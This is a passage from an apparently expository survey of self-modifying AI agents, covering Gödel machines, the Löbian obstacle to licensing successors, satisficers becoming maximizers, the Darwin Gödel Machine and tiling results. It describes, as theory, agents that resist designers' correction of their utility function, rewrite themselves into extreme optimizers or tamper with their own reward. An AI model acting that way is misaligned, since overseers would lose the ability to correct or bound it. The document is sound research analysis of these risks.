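A fixed fallback avoids both obstacles. If the fallback is to keep the present solver for the remaining 100 steps and never search again, its value is 50. The machine can prove that A is worth 80, so A passes under either criterion, "better" or "no worse". T's possible inconsistency doesn't affect this comparison, because the fallback no longer acts on proofs. The machine may accept 80 when waiting would have yielded 86. The meliorizer's licensing proof uses this kind of fallback, although that proof still needs the parent to trust the successor's theory.

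Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed target theorem, with "≥" in place of ">". This version lets a machine accept an exact copy of itself without trusting T, since switching to the copy and carrying on have the same value by definition. A meliorizer with a fixed fallback cannot license the same copy as easily, because it has to show that the copy's future choices are no worse than that fallback. The Gödel machine's fallback is to carry on, so it never has to justify carrying on.

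Relaxing the condition from ">" to "≥" makes little difference to a rewrite such as A, because it matters only where the two sides might be equal. If the machine cannot rule out that carrying on leads to the best available program, it has to prove that A is at least as good as that program.

The button from the procrastination paradox is such a case. Suppose the machine runs forever, pressing the button at any time is worth 1, and never pressing it is worth 0. At every step the machine faces the same choice and searches in the same way, and its present solver never presses. If a sound T proved that switching to a program that presses is strictly better than carrying on, the searcher would find the same proof at the next step. Carrying on would then also lead to a press and be worth 1, so the proven statement would be false. A sound T therefore cannot prove it, and the machine never presses.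 If the switch only has to be at least as good as carrying on ("≥"), the machine can press at once, since 1 is the highest possible value. Discounted rewards at every step also solve the problem, as they did for the meliorizer.

### Early criticism and Schmidhuber's answers

Soon after Schmidhuber's proposal, Yudkowsky (2004) argued in a mailing-list message, *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, that before a Gödel machine can adopt a new proof verifier, it has to prove that whatever the verifier accepts is true, which is the soundness schema again. Goertzel replied that it should be enough to prove the weaker condition that whatever the new verifier accepts is either true or something the old verifier would also have accepted.

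Goertzel's condition fits a machine that compares itself with its unchanged self. Such a machine could prove the condition for a verifier that checks the same proofs with better-organized code by comparing the two programs. But the condition shows only that the new verifier adds no errors of its own. A verifier that accepted nothing would also meet it, so the machine would still have to show that the change loses no useful rewrites. Even a verifier that accepts exactly the same proofs may accept them sooner, which raises the problem with the faster searcher.

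Schmidhuber does not appear to have answered the 2014 argument in print, but he had already addressed undecidability in general. In *Gödel Machines*, he says that the machine will ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, and that humans face the same limits. Ignoring such an improvement does not violate the optimality theorem. The comparison with humans is weaker, because people often act without proof. For example, they protect bank transfers with encryption that relies on factoring being hard, which no one has proved.

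Schmidhuber's own earlier "success-story algorithm" relies on evidence. It lets a learner modify itself, then undoes any modifications that are not followed by a lasting increase in its rate of reward. He considered the Gödel machine far more powerful in theory, because measurements of past success do not show that a modification is optimal.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) returned to evidence, testing each changed version of an AI system on programming tasks. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to such a system are beneficial. A tool for running tests might seem certain to help a program that writes code, for instance, but it could confuse a model trained to work with different tools.

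The system starts with one coding agent, a program built around a large pretrained model that can run commands and edit files. The model itself never changes. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, and that agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores no higher than its parent. Its score and the number of working offspring it already has affect how often the system later picks it as a parent, but every agent in the archive keeps some chance of selection.

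After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from real software projects, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, success rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had added more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. Much of the gain carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the model used during the search, success on SWE-bench rose from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent.

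Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions. In one, the first agent made all the modifications, and progress soon slowed. In the other, the system kept only the latest working agent, so a poor modification held back everything after it. In the full SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have ended that lineage. A Gödel machine could in principle accept a temporary loss, since its utility covers the rest of its life, but it would have to prove that a later gain would follow.

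The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive also removes the need for an upper bound on the value of waiting, because the system keeps the old version while it tries the new one and can return to either. A Gödel machine runs only once, so it must either switch or wait.

In exchange, it gives up any guarantee about a new version. A test covers only a sample of tasks, and the system has to run a new agent to determine whether it is acceptable. That is reasonable only where a failed trial does no harm, so Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, which serve much the same purpose as a null outcome. The scores are also uncertain. The best agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. Picking the highest score from a small sample tends to favour agents whose scores were partly due to luck.

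The system also assumes that an agent that is better at programming tasks will be better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the tests leave out a property such as safety, repeated self-modification could make a flaw worse with each generation. They found no harmful behaviour in their agents. Unlike a Gödel machine, which may rewrite all of its software, their agents cannot change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

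Other systems relax some of these limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent let the system edit its own self-modification procedure. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure based on clades, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Its designers intend this measure to approximate the Gödel machine's criterion. It estimates the value of later rewrites from the record of an agent's descendants, whereas Schmidhuber's machine has to bound that value by proof.

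## What is lost by settling for good enough

The licensing proofs suggest an argument that self-improving agents will not hold out for the best action:

1. An agent that keeps improving itself has to license successors, because rewriting its own code counts as building one.
2. It licenses a successor only by proving that building it meets its criterion of action.
3. If the criterion is optimality, no such proof is available outside very simple worlds.
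4. If the criterion is a fixed standard or a fallback, a proof is available under stated conditions.
5. So an agent that keeps improving itself will use a standard or a fallback.

Premise 2 leaves out agents that trust a successor on weaker evidence than proof. Premise 3 describes what people have proved so far, so a new proof could overturn it. Even if every premise holds, the conclusion is only about which designs can keep rewriting themselves, and those designs may still perform badly. For example, a delivery planner that accepts any route under 5,000 kilometres could license successor after successor and still choose a route of thousands of kilometres to deliver a parcel next door.

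Another argument for settling is that it can take less computation, and this argument does not depend on proof. Herbert Simon, who introduced the distinction between maximizing and satisficing in 1956, observed that people often lack the mental resources to find the best option. A satisficer can stop at the first action that meets its standard, while a maximizer that works through its options has to evaluate them all. Suppose there are a million candidate programs and one in a hundred meets the standard. A satisficer that tests them in random order needs about 100 tests on average, and the maximizer needs a million. The advantage shrinks as the standard rises. If only one program qualifies, the satisficer needs about 500,000 tests on average, and if none does, it needs a million too.

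The time spent searching is a reason to stop early, but it doesn't favour a fixed standard over other stopping rules. A maximizer can count search time as a loss and stop once it expects another test to lose more than it gains. To do that, it needs an estimate of what further searching would find, and a proof-based agent can rarely prove such an estimate.

### Waste that the criterion permits

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed how much expected utility a satisficer may give up. Suppose its standard is an expected utility of 2 × 10¹⁵ and it knows a plan worth 10¹⁶. It may carry out the plan with a probability of only 30 per cent and otherwise do something worthless, because the average is 0.3 × 10¹⁶ = 3 × 10¹⁵, which is 10¹⁵ above the standard. Even if the alternative is harmful, with a utility of −1.4 × 10¹⁵, the average is still slightly above the standard.

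In general, a satisficer with standard θ and a plan worth *v* may drop the plan for a worthless alternative with a probability of up to 1 − θ/*v*, which is 80 per cent here. Arbital's *Other-izing* has a milder case, with a standard of 0.95 and a policy worth 0.98, in which the satisficer may follow a worthless policy about 3 per cent of the time. A designer can reduce the waste by setting the standard close to the best achievable value, but only if they know roughly what that value is. If the standard in Arbital's case were 0.99, no policy would pass and the satisficer would do nothing.

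The rule that repaired the satisficer's licensing proof for expected utility would prevent some of this. It requires the successor to observe every relevant variable before acting, including the result of any random draw. Once the draw has gone against the plan, a harmful action no longer meets the criterion. Doing nothing still meets it, because the criterion always accepts the null outcome, so the agent may do nothing in the other 70 per cent of cases.

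A meliorizer's losses depend on its fallback. In another example from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, an asteroid is about to kill seven billion people, and a meliorizer considers a program that would save 1,000 of them. If its fallback would save nobody, it can accept the program, even if another program could save everyone. A meliorizer that knew a plan to save all seven billion could also carry it out with a probability of one in seven million and otherwise do nothing, which would save 1,000 people on average.

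### Raising the fallback, or relying on the suggester

One reply is that saving 1,000 people need only be a first step. Each time the meliorizer accepts a plan, it can make that plan its new fallback, so the next plan has to save at least 1,000. The licensing proof allows this because it requires the successor's fallback to be at least as good as the parent's.

The result then never falls, but it can rise very slowly. The agent can accept a plan that saves 1,001 people, then one that saves 1,002, while the asteroid gets closer. If the first plan uses up the only rocket, no later plan can replace it. Requiring a minimum gain makes improvement faster but can stop it early. Suppose each new plan has to save at least twice as many people as the last. At most 22 such steps fit between 1,000 people and seven billion, but an agent with a plan that saves 3.6 billion would refuse one that saves all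 seven billion, because that is less than double.

The agent could instead raise its fallback while searching, and act only when time runs short. It would then never choose the 1,000 after proving that it could save more. In effect, it would rank actions by their highest proven lower bounds, so it would favour plans whose merits are easy to prove. A raised fallback can also block a good successor. Once the greenhouse controller adopts the screens as its fallback, it can no longer license the new controller.

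The other reply is to leave quality to the suggester. In the model of Fallenstein and Soares, a good suggester would propose the plan that saves everyone before the one that saves 1,000. But the parent has proved nothing about the suggester, and a hostile one could always propose the worst action that passes the verifier. A very capable suggester raises a different concern for designers who chose satisficing to avoid extreme plans. If it searches hard for the highest-utility plan that passes, the whole system behaves much like a maximizer.

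### Successors of a different design

Neither reply addresses what a successor may want in addition to its parent's goal. Suppose the parent's goal is G and the successor insists on both G and a further condition H. The successor does *b* only after proving "if the successor does *b*, then either both G and H, or N". Since "either both G and H, or N" implies "G or N", the parent can license the successor by the usual derivation, even though H is not part of the parent's goal.

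In the register problem, H might be "the first register holds the smaller number". The successor would then write 2 and 6 but never 6 and 2, which does no harm. But H might also be "every other machine in the building is switched off". Neither G nor N refers to the other machines, so the parent has no grounds to object.

Later generations can add conditions but cannot drop old ones. The successor judges its own successors by "G and H, or N", so they have to satisfy H too. As conditions accumulate, fewer actions qualify, and the agents end in the null outcome more often. A designer could prevent harmful additions by writing everything that matters into G, but would first need a complete statement of what matters.

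A meliorizer with a utility function that covers the other machines does somewhat better, because switching them off lowers the plan's utility. It may still accept that loss if the result is no worse than its fallback. A maximizer would reject any addition that made the successor worse than some available alternative.

A standard or a fallback restricts a successor's results and not its design. The successor therefore need not be a satisficer or a meliorizer at all. For example, a meliorizer can license a proof-based maximizer that uses a suitable fallback policy *f*′ when its proof search fails:

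1. For every observation *o*′, the successor either takes its fallback action *f*′(*o*′) or has a proof in T′ that its action is at least as good as every available action.
2. The fallback is one of the available actions. So in the second case, T′ also proves that the successor's action is no worse than *f*′(*o*′).
3. This is the fact about the successor's code from which the meliorizer's derivation starts, and the rest of the derivation is unchanged.

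A satisficer needs the additional premise that, in every situation the successor might face, some available action meets the standard. Otherwise, the best action could fall short of the standard without being the null outcome, as when the shortest route is 700 kilometres long and the limit is 500.

A line of meliorizers can produce a maximizer, which complicates the argument for satisficing designs. By the known methods, a maximizer usually cannot license another maximizer, so it would stay as it is, perhaps taking its fallback action forever. Agents that keep improving themselves must avoid such dead ends, but the meliorizer's criterion does not ensure that they do.

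In Arbital's terms, satisficing and meliorizing are *reflectively consistent* because such agents can approve successors of their own kind, but not *reflectively stable* because they can also approve other kinds. An analysis of a satisficer's behavior may therefore stop applying after the agent first rewrites itself.

### Do satisficers want to become maximizers?

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, made a stronger claim. His satisficer is content once its expected utility reaches a certain level. If utility is the number of paperclips and the level is 9, the agent can stop when it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten. He argued that, in general,

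> E(U | there is an agent that maximizes U) ≥ E(U | there is an agent that satisfices U)

where E(U | …) is the expected utility in the stated case. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes makes another. So if a satisficer has a complicated strategy for reaching its level, it can instead turn itself into a maximizer and leave the strategy to that. If rewriting itself is simple, this is the easier way. Armstrong concluded that, without well-designed rules against such rewrites, people should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

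The inequality has exceptions, such as when other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers. A commenter suggested that a satisficer might make modest demands to avoid the opposition that trying to take over the world would provoke. But even where the inequality holds, it supports a weaker claim than the title's. If remaining a satisficer reaches the level, becoming a maximizer does too, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. It has a reason to change only if remaining a satisficer would fall short.

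A commenter called BruceyB gave such a case. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, but she gets 10 if she declines. Sally knows she would accept the 9 because it meets her target, so her expected utility at the start is the average of 8 and 9, or 8.5. A maximizer would decline and average 9. Sally can meet her target only by rewriting herself as a maximizer, so she becomes one.

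The example depends on how Sally chooses between two acceptable offers. If she would decline the 9 with probability *p*, her expected utility at the start is 8.5 + *p*/2, which reaches 9 only when *p* = 1. She can achieve that with the rule "decline the first offer", without becoming a maximizer. Another commenter pointed out that a satisficer using updateless decision theory would choose its whole strategy at the start, and would decline the first offer without rewriting itself. Armstrong replied that such an agent would already behave like a maximizer in this case. It would still differ from a maximizer when several strategies reach the target, because it could choose any of them.

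Sally's difficulty also shows a limit of the satisficer's licensing proof, which requires every case to meet the standard or end in the null outcome. Losing the toss gives 8, which does neither unless the designer counts it as the null outcome. Arbital describes satisficing as reflectively consistent, but Armstrong (2017) denies this in *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*. The proof's limit helps to reconcile these views, because satisficers can approve their own kind under the proof's conditions, but Sally's situation does not meet them.

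Other commenters questioned the definition of a satisficer. Armstrong's agent applies its limit to the *expected* number of paperclips, so it would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ of them, because the expected number is 10. One commenter thought it more natural to cap the utility of each outcome at 9 paperclips before averaging. The same gamble is then worth 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the agent would reject it and make 9 paperclips instead.

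Another commenter called Armstrong's claim a tautology, arguing that Armstrong had given the agent a maximizer's utility function and added a stopping rule from outside, so the agent treats the rule as an obstacle. If the stopping point is part of the utility function, the agent gains nothing by making more paperclips after reaching it. If the function also penalizes making too many, the agent would prefer *not* to become a maximizer of paperclips. Armstrong answered that an agent with a capped utility function is already a maximizer, but of a different function. The two then agreed that their disagreement was about terminology.

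The choice of definition affects what the agent does, however, and an agent that maximizes a capped utility function may still go to extremes to make success more certain. In Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an AI gets utility 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds nothing, but the AI still prefers a 0.9999 probability of success to 0.999. It will therefore turn all the matter within reach into pink cars if doing so makes it slightly more certain that at least one car is pink. A satisficer that accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95 could paint one car and stop. But it could also accept the extreme plan, or a plan to build a maximizer to paint the car, because both meet the same threshold.

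Requiring the agent to *keep* meeting its standard does not help. Armstrong remarked that such an agent could blind itself or switch itself off as soon as its expected utility met the standard, because its expected utility could not fall without new information.

Despite these objections, a satisficer may still become a maximizer, and in some situations it would have to stop being the kind of agent it is. How likely it is to become a maximizer depends on the order in which it considers its options, which the criterion doesn't specify. A proof-based satisficer would also need a proof that the maximizer meets its standard. Such a proof is easy to find for the proof-based maximizer with a suitable fallback, but probably hard to find for a program that pursues the highest utility by guesswork, unless a verifier checks each of the program's actions.

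### Restricting the design as well

In his 2017 post, Armstrong proposed a *doubly-bounded satisficer*, an agent that keeps its expected utility between two limits. If the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, the agent cannot license a maximizer that would achieve 0.9 or a minimizer that would achieve 0.1. It may still turn itself into a maximizer of some other function, such as one that equals 1 when the original utility is between the limits and 0 otherwise. Armstrong did not consider the design directly useful, but offered it as an example of an agent that does not immediately want to maximize its original utility.

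Another approach is to require the least drastic action that meets the standard. A commenter on Armstrong's *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015) describes a well-behaved satisficer as one that minimizes a second quantity among all the actions that pass, but notes that this gives up the computational simplicity that makes satisficers useful, since the agent has a second optimization problem to solve. A proof-based agent would also have to prove that no other acceptable action was less drastic, so it would again have to compare an action with every alternative.

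Arbital describes Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* as a partial remedy. Roughly, it ranks the outcomes that could follow from a null action and picks one at random from, say, the top 1 per cent. No outcome then becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was by default. If a maximizer had a one-in-a-billion chance of arising by default, the quantilizer would raise that to at most one in ten million. It is therefore less likely than a satisficer to build a maximizer. But it may also miss good long-term outcomes that are very unlikely by default. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* presents the SatisfIA project, which is working on agents whose goals are constraints to fulfil rather than a function to maximize.

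Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were not satisfied with any of the three criteria. Arbital treats the search for a replacement, which it calls an "other-izer", as an open problem. The replacement should suit agents with limited computing power and be able to approve successors of its own kind, but preferably not approve successors that abandon it.

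## Whether the argument reaches maximizers that do not rely on proof

An ordinary expected-utility maximizer takes the action with the highest estimated value and needs no proof that the estimate is correct. Suppose the greenhouse controller estimates, from records of similar installations, that installing the new controller is worth 0.65, compared with 0.6 for closing the screens and 0.5 for the fixed heating. It then installs the new controller. The proof-based maximizer could not choose among the same three options because it could not prove how installing the new controller compared with closing the screens.

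Hibbard (2015) remarks in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that some agents based on logical proof are not utility maximizers. This description fits satisficers and meliorizers, whose criteria do not require the best action, but not every agent that uses proofs, since Hibbard counts the Gödel machine as a utility maximizer. The agents that can license successors are not maximizers, and a maximizer that cannot act without proof is unusual, so results about either may have little bearing on maximizers in general. Hibbard considers it difficult to prove that an AI system has ethical properties, and proposes estimating and minimizing the probability of failure.

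### Why Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

Armstrong's 2013 post *Probabilistic Löb theorem* gives a further reason for doubt. The proof of Löb's theorem fails if "the agent has a proof of A" is replaced with "the agent gives A a probability of at least 0.99". To see where, suppose the agent is sure that if it gives A a probability of at least 0.99, then A is true. As in the original proof, let L be a sentence equivalent to "if the agent gives L a probability of at least 0.99, then A".

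1. Suppose the agent gives L a probability of at least 0.99. It then gives at least 0.99 to "if the agent gives L at least 0.99, then A".
2. Suppose it also gives at least 0.99 to the statement that it gives L at least 0.99.
3. Each of these two premises may be false with a probability of up to 0.01, so the agent can conclude only that A has a probability of at least 0.98.
4. The original assumption covers only sentences with a probability of at least 0.99, so it does not apply to A.

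A higher threshold doesn't help, because if two claims each have a probability of 0.999, the probability that both are true may be only 0.998. Two formal proofs, by contrast, combine into a third that is just as certain.

A commenter on Armstrong's post asked whether another proof might establish the probabilistic version of Löb's theorem. The reply was that none could if a result by Christiano and colleagues is correct. They argued that an agent can consistently assign probabilities while knowing them to within any margin, however small, but not exactly. Any such assignment violates the theorem. The margin is necessary because of sentences such as "the agent gives this sentence a probability below 0.3", which is true if the agent gives it 0.29 and false if it gives it 0.3. An agent that is slightly unsure of its own probability can give the sentence almost exactly 0.3 without contradiction.

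An agent that gives up formal proof can still face the obstacle from Löb's theorem. Ahrenbach shows that KD45, a common logic of belief, becomes inconsistent once it admits self-referential sentences, even though it allows an agent to believe falsehoods. One of its axioms is that the agent does not believe a contradiction, which amounts to "if the agent believes 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, the agent then believes 0 = 1. KD45 treats belief as all or nothing, so confidence does not fall along a chain of reasoning. Degrees of confidence remove the obstacle, and Ahrenbach proposes two other logics of knowledge and belief that also avoid it.

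According to the post *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, probabilistic agents face no Löbian obstacle to trusting themselves, but useful results that depend on Löb's theorem no longer carry over directly. One such result shows that programs can cooperate because each can prove that the other will.

### Procrastination in probabilistic logic

Giving up proof does not end the trouble with self-reference. Fallenstein and Soares pointed out that the procrastination paradox returns in the system of Christiano and colleagues. The derivation below reconstructs how this can happen to a maximizer. It uses the system's reflection principle, which states that if the agent's probability for a sentence lies strictly between two fractions, the agent is certain that its probability lies strictly between them.

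Suppose an endless series of versions of one agent can press a button. A pressed button is worth 1 to every version, but the version that presses it loses 0.1 for the effort. Pressing is therefore worth 0.9, and waiting is worth the probability that a later version presses. Each version maximizes its expected utility, so it presses if that probability is below 0.9 and otherwise waits. Let Bₙ be the sentence "version *n* or a later version presses the button", and let P be the probability function that all the versions share.

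1. Suppose P(Bₙ₊₁) is below 0.9. By the reflection principle, the agent is certain of this. It knows its own rule, so it is certain that version *n* presses, and P(Bₙ) = 1.
2. Suppose instead that P(Bₙ₊₁) is at least 0.9. Since Bₙ follows from Bₙ₊₁, P(Bₙ) is also at least 0.9.
3. So P(Bₙ) is at least 0.9 for every *n*.
4. No version therefore has a probability below 0.9 that a later version will press, and no version presses.

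Every version is at least 90 per cent confident of an event that never happens. If P(Bₙ₊₁) is above 0.9, the agent is also certain that version *n* will wait. A probability of 0 for each of the first thousand versions, or the first million, is consistent with a high probability that some later version presses. The conflict appears only when the probabilities for all the infinitely many versions are added up, and the system does not require that sum to match the probability that some version presses.

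Hibbard's general answer to difficulties of this kind is to define AI systems using only finite sets, which he considers adequate for a finite universe. The paradox then disappears, as it does in any finite chain of successors. However, finiteness does not help an agent with limited time predict a successor that computes for longer than the agent can.

In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky announced the work of Christiano and colleagues and cautioned that it did not resolve the Löbian obstacle. According to Yudkowsky, resolving it would require a runnable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it. The proof by Christiano and colleagues provides neither, because it shows that suitable probabilities exist but not how to calculate them.

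### Exact maximizers that foresee their own changes

Some positive results avoid these questions by assuming an agent that calculates perfectly. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, consider an agent that chooses at every step both an action in the outside world and the policy it will follow from the next step on. It receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step, and each step of delay multiplies the weight of that utility by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

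Whether such an agent harms itself depends on how it evaluates the future. In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets one command replace the agent's utility function with a constant 1, so every situation counts as perfect. An agent that judges the future by whatever utility function it will have at the time wants to use the command. An agent that ignores how changes to itself affect its later choices is indifferent, and may damage itself by accident. A *realistic* agent foresees those effects and judges them by its present utility function. It expects to win fewer games after the change, so it leaves the function alone.

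Their main theorem says that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. The proof goes step by step. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers a new policy that would choose badly after one possible observation. The new policy does worse than the original after that observation and no better after any other. Because the agent gives every observation a positive probability, the new policy has lower expected utility, so the agent rejects it. The theorem covers only the situations that the agent's own choices lead to, so a later policy may still act badly in situations the agent will never reach.

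Hibbard proved a weaker result in 2012, that *some* optimal policy never modifies itself. This leaves open the possibility that other optimal policies make harmful changes, which the 2016 theorem rules out for realistic agents.

The agent does not search for proofs, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise. But the theorem removes the burden of optimality by assuming that the agent knows a policy's exact expected utility, including the effects of every later choice, before adopting it. This violates the Vingean principle, since the parent has in effect already done the successor's thinking. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well. They also assume that the agent knows which actions modify it, and that neither its utility nor its observations depend on the modifications themselves. An environment that rewarded agents for changing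 their code would violate the last assumption.

An unwelcome consequence of the theorem is that a realistic agent resists its designers' attempts to correct a utility function they got wrong. It may also remove a routine that makes it explore because, by its current estimates, exploration usually lowers expected utility.

### Small errors that grow

The theorem might seem to suggest that an almost perfect maximizer is almost safe. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, used the same model to show that this can be false. They call an agent an ε-optimizer if the expected utility of its choice is at most ε below the best available, counting all discounted future utility. Suppose an agent that can modify itself is an ε-optimizer at the first step. At step *t*, its expected loss of future utility, valued from that step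 onward, can be as high as

> min( ε / γᵗ⁻¹ , 1 / (1 − γ) )

The first quantity follows from discounting. A loss of δ at step *t* counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at step 1, so an agent that tolerates a loss of ε at step 1 also tolerates any later loss whose discounted value is at most ε. The second quantity is the most utility the agent could have received from step *t* on.

Suppose γ is 0.9, so the agent can receive at most 10, and ε is 0.1, which is one per cent of that. The permitted loss grows to about 1 by step 23 and to the full 10 by step 45, so by then the agent may have adopted a policy that achieves nothing. With γ at 0.99 and the same one per cent tolerance, the permitted loss takes until step 460 to reach the maximum. An ε-optimizer that cannot modify itself and meets the standard in every situation never loses more than ε.

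The bound is an average over the observations the agent might make, so a particular agent can lose everything much sooner. If an early observation has probability 0.01, an agent with γ = 0.9 can plan to waste all its future utility after that observation. The plan lowers its expected utility by at most 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, which is within its tolerance.

Discounting prevented the meliorizer from postponing the button forever, because delay reduced its reward. Here, however, discounting makes a later disaster look small in advance. Tětek and colleagues note that the deterioration does not matter to someone who really values the future this way. It does matter if the designer introduced discounting only to make the calculations manageable.

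An agent with mistaken beliefs or goals does better, as long as it optimizes perfectly. The table gives the worst-case bounds, with examples for γ = 0.9 and a maximum future utility of 10.

| Source of error | Bound on the loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choices fall short of the best by up to ε at the start | min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)) | ε = 0.1: grows to 10 by step 45 |
| Utility at each step is wrong by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | ε = 0.01: 0.2 at any step |
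| Probabilities of observations are wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | ε = 0.01: about 1.65 at any step |

The last two bounds do not grow with time. A perfect optimizer with slightly wrong beliefs keeps maximizing the same slightly wrong quantity and never adopts a policy it expects to be worse. The same holds for an agent that discounts the future somewhat too steeply. But an imperfect optimizer may hand control to a worse optimizer, which may in turn choose an even worse one.

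These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that typical agents reach them. They also assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time and that no human ever corrects it. But a maximizer with limited computing power makes imperfect choices, so the theorem for exact maximizers is little reassurance in its case. Knowing about its own errors would not necessarily help the agent, since its reasoning about them could contain errors of the same size.

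### Updateless agents that trust their later choices

Demski and colleagues looked for results that respect the Vingean principle. They say that a design tiles if an agent with that design has no motive to change it. Tiling differs from licensing because the agent doesn't have to show that its unchanged self will do well, only that none of the changes it could make looks better to it.

Their agents follow updateless decision theory, of which Wei Dai proposed two versions. Both rank options by their expected utility before the agent has observed anything. A UDT 1.1 agent chooses a complete plan, with a response to every possible observation, while a UDT 1.0 agent chooses one response at a time and so can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks an agent twice to press a red or a green button, telling it each time which try it is on and erasing its memory in between. The agent wins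 $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. A UDT 1.0 agent that expects to press red on the other try will press red now, while a UDT 1.1 agent plans to press green twice.

An agent using UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself, assuming fairness, which means that utility depends on what an agent does and not on how its code produces that behaviour. Any plan that includes self-modification has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour without it, and under fairness the two are worth the same. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in one enormous calculation and never has to trust a later choice.

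Their main theorem concerns UDT 1.0. Suppose the greenhouse controller chooses a heating level in the evening and a vent setting in the morning. In the evening, it can also rewrite its code to fix the morning's vent setting in advance. The theorem says that it has no strict preference for doing so, under five assumptions:

- A modification fixes the response to exactly one other observation and cannot force further modifications.
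- Fixing a response in advance is worth the same as giving that response anyway, with the same outward behaviour in the evening.
- The agent expects the best choice, whatever it turns out to be, to achieve at least the best value. This is *faith in joint argmax*, where "argmax" means the option with the highest value.
- The morning response that looks best by itself also belongs to the best combination of evening and morning actions.
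- The agent is certain that its later choices will follow the UDT 1.0 rule, though it need not know what they will be.

Let V(*a*, *b*) be the expected utility of heating level *a* in the evening and vent setting *b* in the morning. The proof compares a modification that fixes *b* with the best evening action that modifies nothing.

1. By the second assumption, the modification is worth V(*a*, *b*), where *a* is the evening action that looks the same from outside.
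2. This is at most the highest value of V for any combination.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the agent expects at least that highest value from some ordinary evening action, given only that its morning response will be the one from the best combination.
4. By the fourth assumption, that response is also the one UDT 1.0 would choose in the morning.
5. By the fifth assumption, the agent is already certain that it will choose this response, so the condition in line 3 adds no information. Some ordinary evening action is therefore worth at least as much as the modification.

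The agent never has to predict the morning's vent setting, and it uses no soundness schema. Most of the difficulty lies in line 3. Suppose that, with the best evening heating, the controller values open vents at 0.75 and closed vents at 0.6, but has not yet compared the two. It assigns probability ⅔ to choosing open vents and ⅓ to choosing closed ones, so the expected value of leaving the choice until morning is ⅔ × 0.75 + ⅓ × 0.6 = 0.7. Fixing open vents now is worth 0.75, so the controller rewrites its code, although its later self would have opened the vents anyway. It could simply compare the values of two settings, but it could not do so for a billion possible morning plans.

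Faith in joint argmax rules this case out by requiring the agent to expect at least 0.75 from a choice it has not yet made. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". The agent does not have to prove how good its successor would be compared with every alternative, as a proof-based maximizer did, but the theorem assumes that its expectations already contain much of that information.

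The restriction to changing one response at a time is also severe, since a real rewrite would usually change many. The agent must also have expectations about its own expectations, which requires a framework like Christiano and colleagues'. Demski and colleagues present their theorems as sketches to develop further, and say that how to handle agents with realistic limits on computation is an open problem.

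### Learning to trust one's own choices

A later note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the assumption in line 3. Its author, Ed, gives no surname and describes himself as a researcher in alignment and quantitative finance who is working on a PhD in mathematics. The note is undated but cites a manuscript from September 2025. Ed published it on his personal website, apparently without peer review, so its longer proofs deserve caution.

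Its first theorem is easy to check. If the agent's expectation of its later choice falls short of the best value by at most ε, the agent prefers a modification by at most ε, because the other steps of the proof add no further error. In the vent example, the shortfall is 0.05, and the controller gains exactly 0.05 by its own estimate when it fixes the vents.

The rest of the note explains how learning can shrink the error. It uses an agent that faces the same decision every round and tests hypotheses, each of which recommends actions and promises rewards. The agent rejects hypotheses whose actions earn less than promised. Under further assumptions, the error averaged over all rounds so far tends to zero, but the agent may still make infinitely many mistakes. For example, if it erred in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it would have made a thousand mistakes after a million rounds, an average of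 one in a thousand. That rate is acceptable for vents that open every morning, but not if a single mistake could destroy the greenhouse.

One assumption is that what the agent does after one observation gives it no information about what it does after another. Ed offers two ways to drop this assumption. The agent can restrict itself to situations where its chosen action is best whatever its other response is, but then it may miss the best overall plan. Or it can commit to trying every combination of actions infinitely often, at a rate that falls towards zero. It can test the combinations without rewriting its code, because under the fairness assumption fixing a response is worth the same as giving it. An agent with only one chance to act cannot use the second method.

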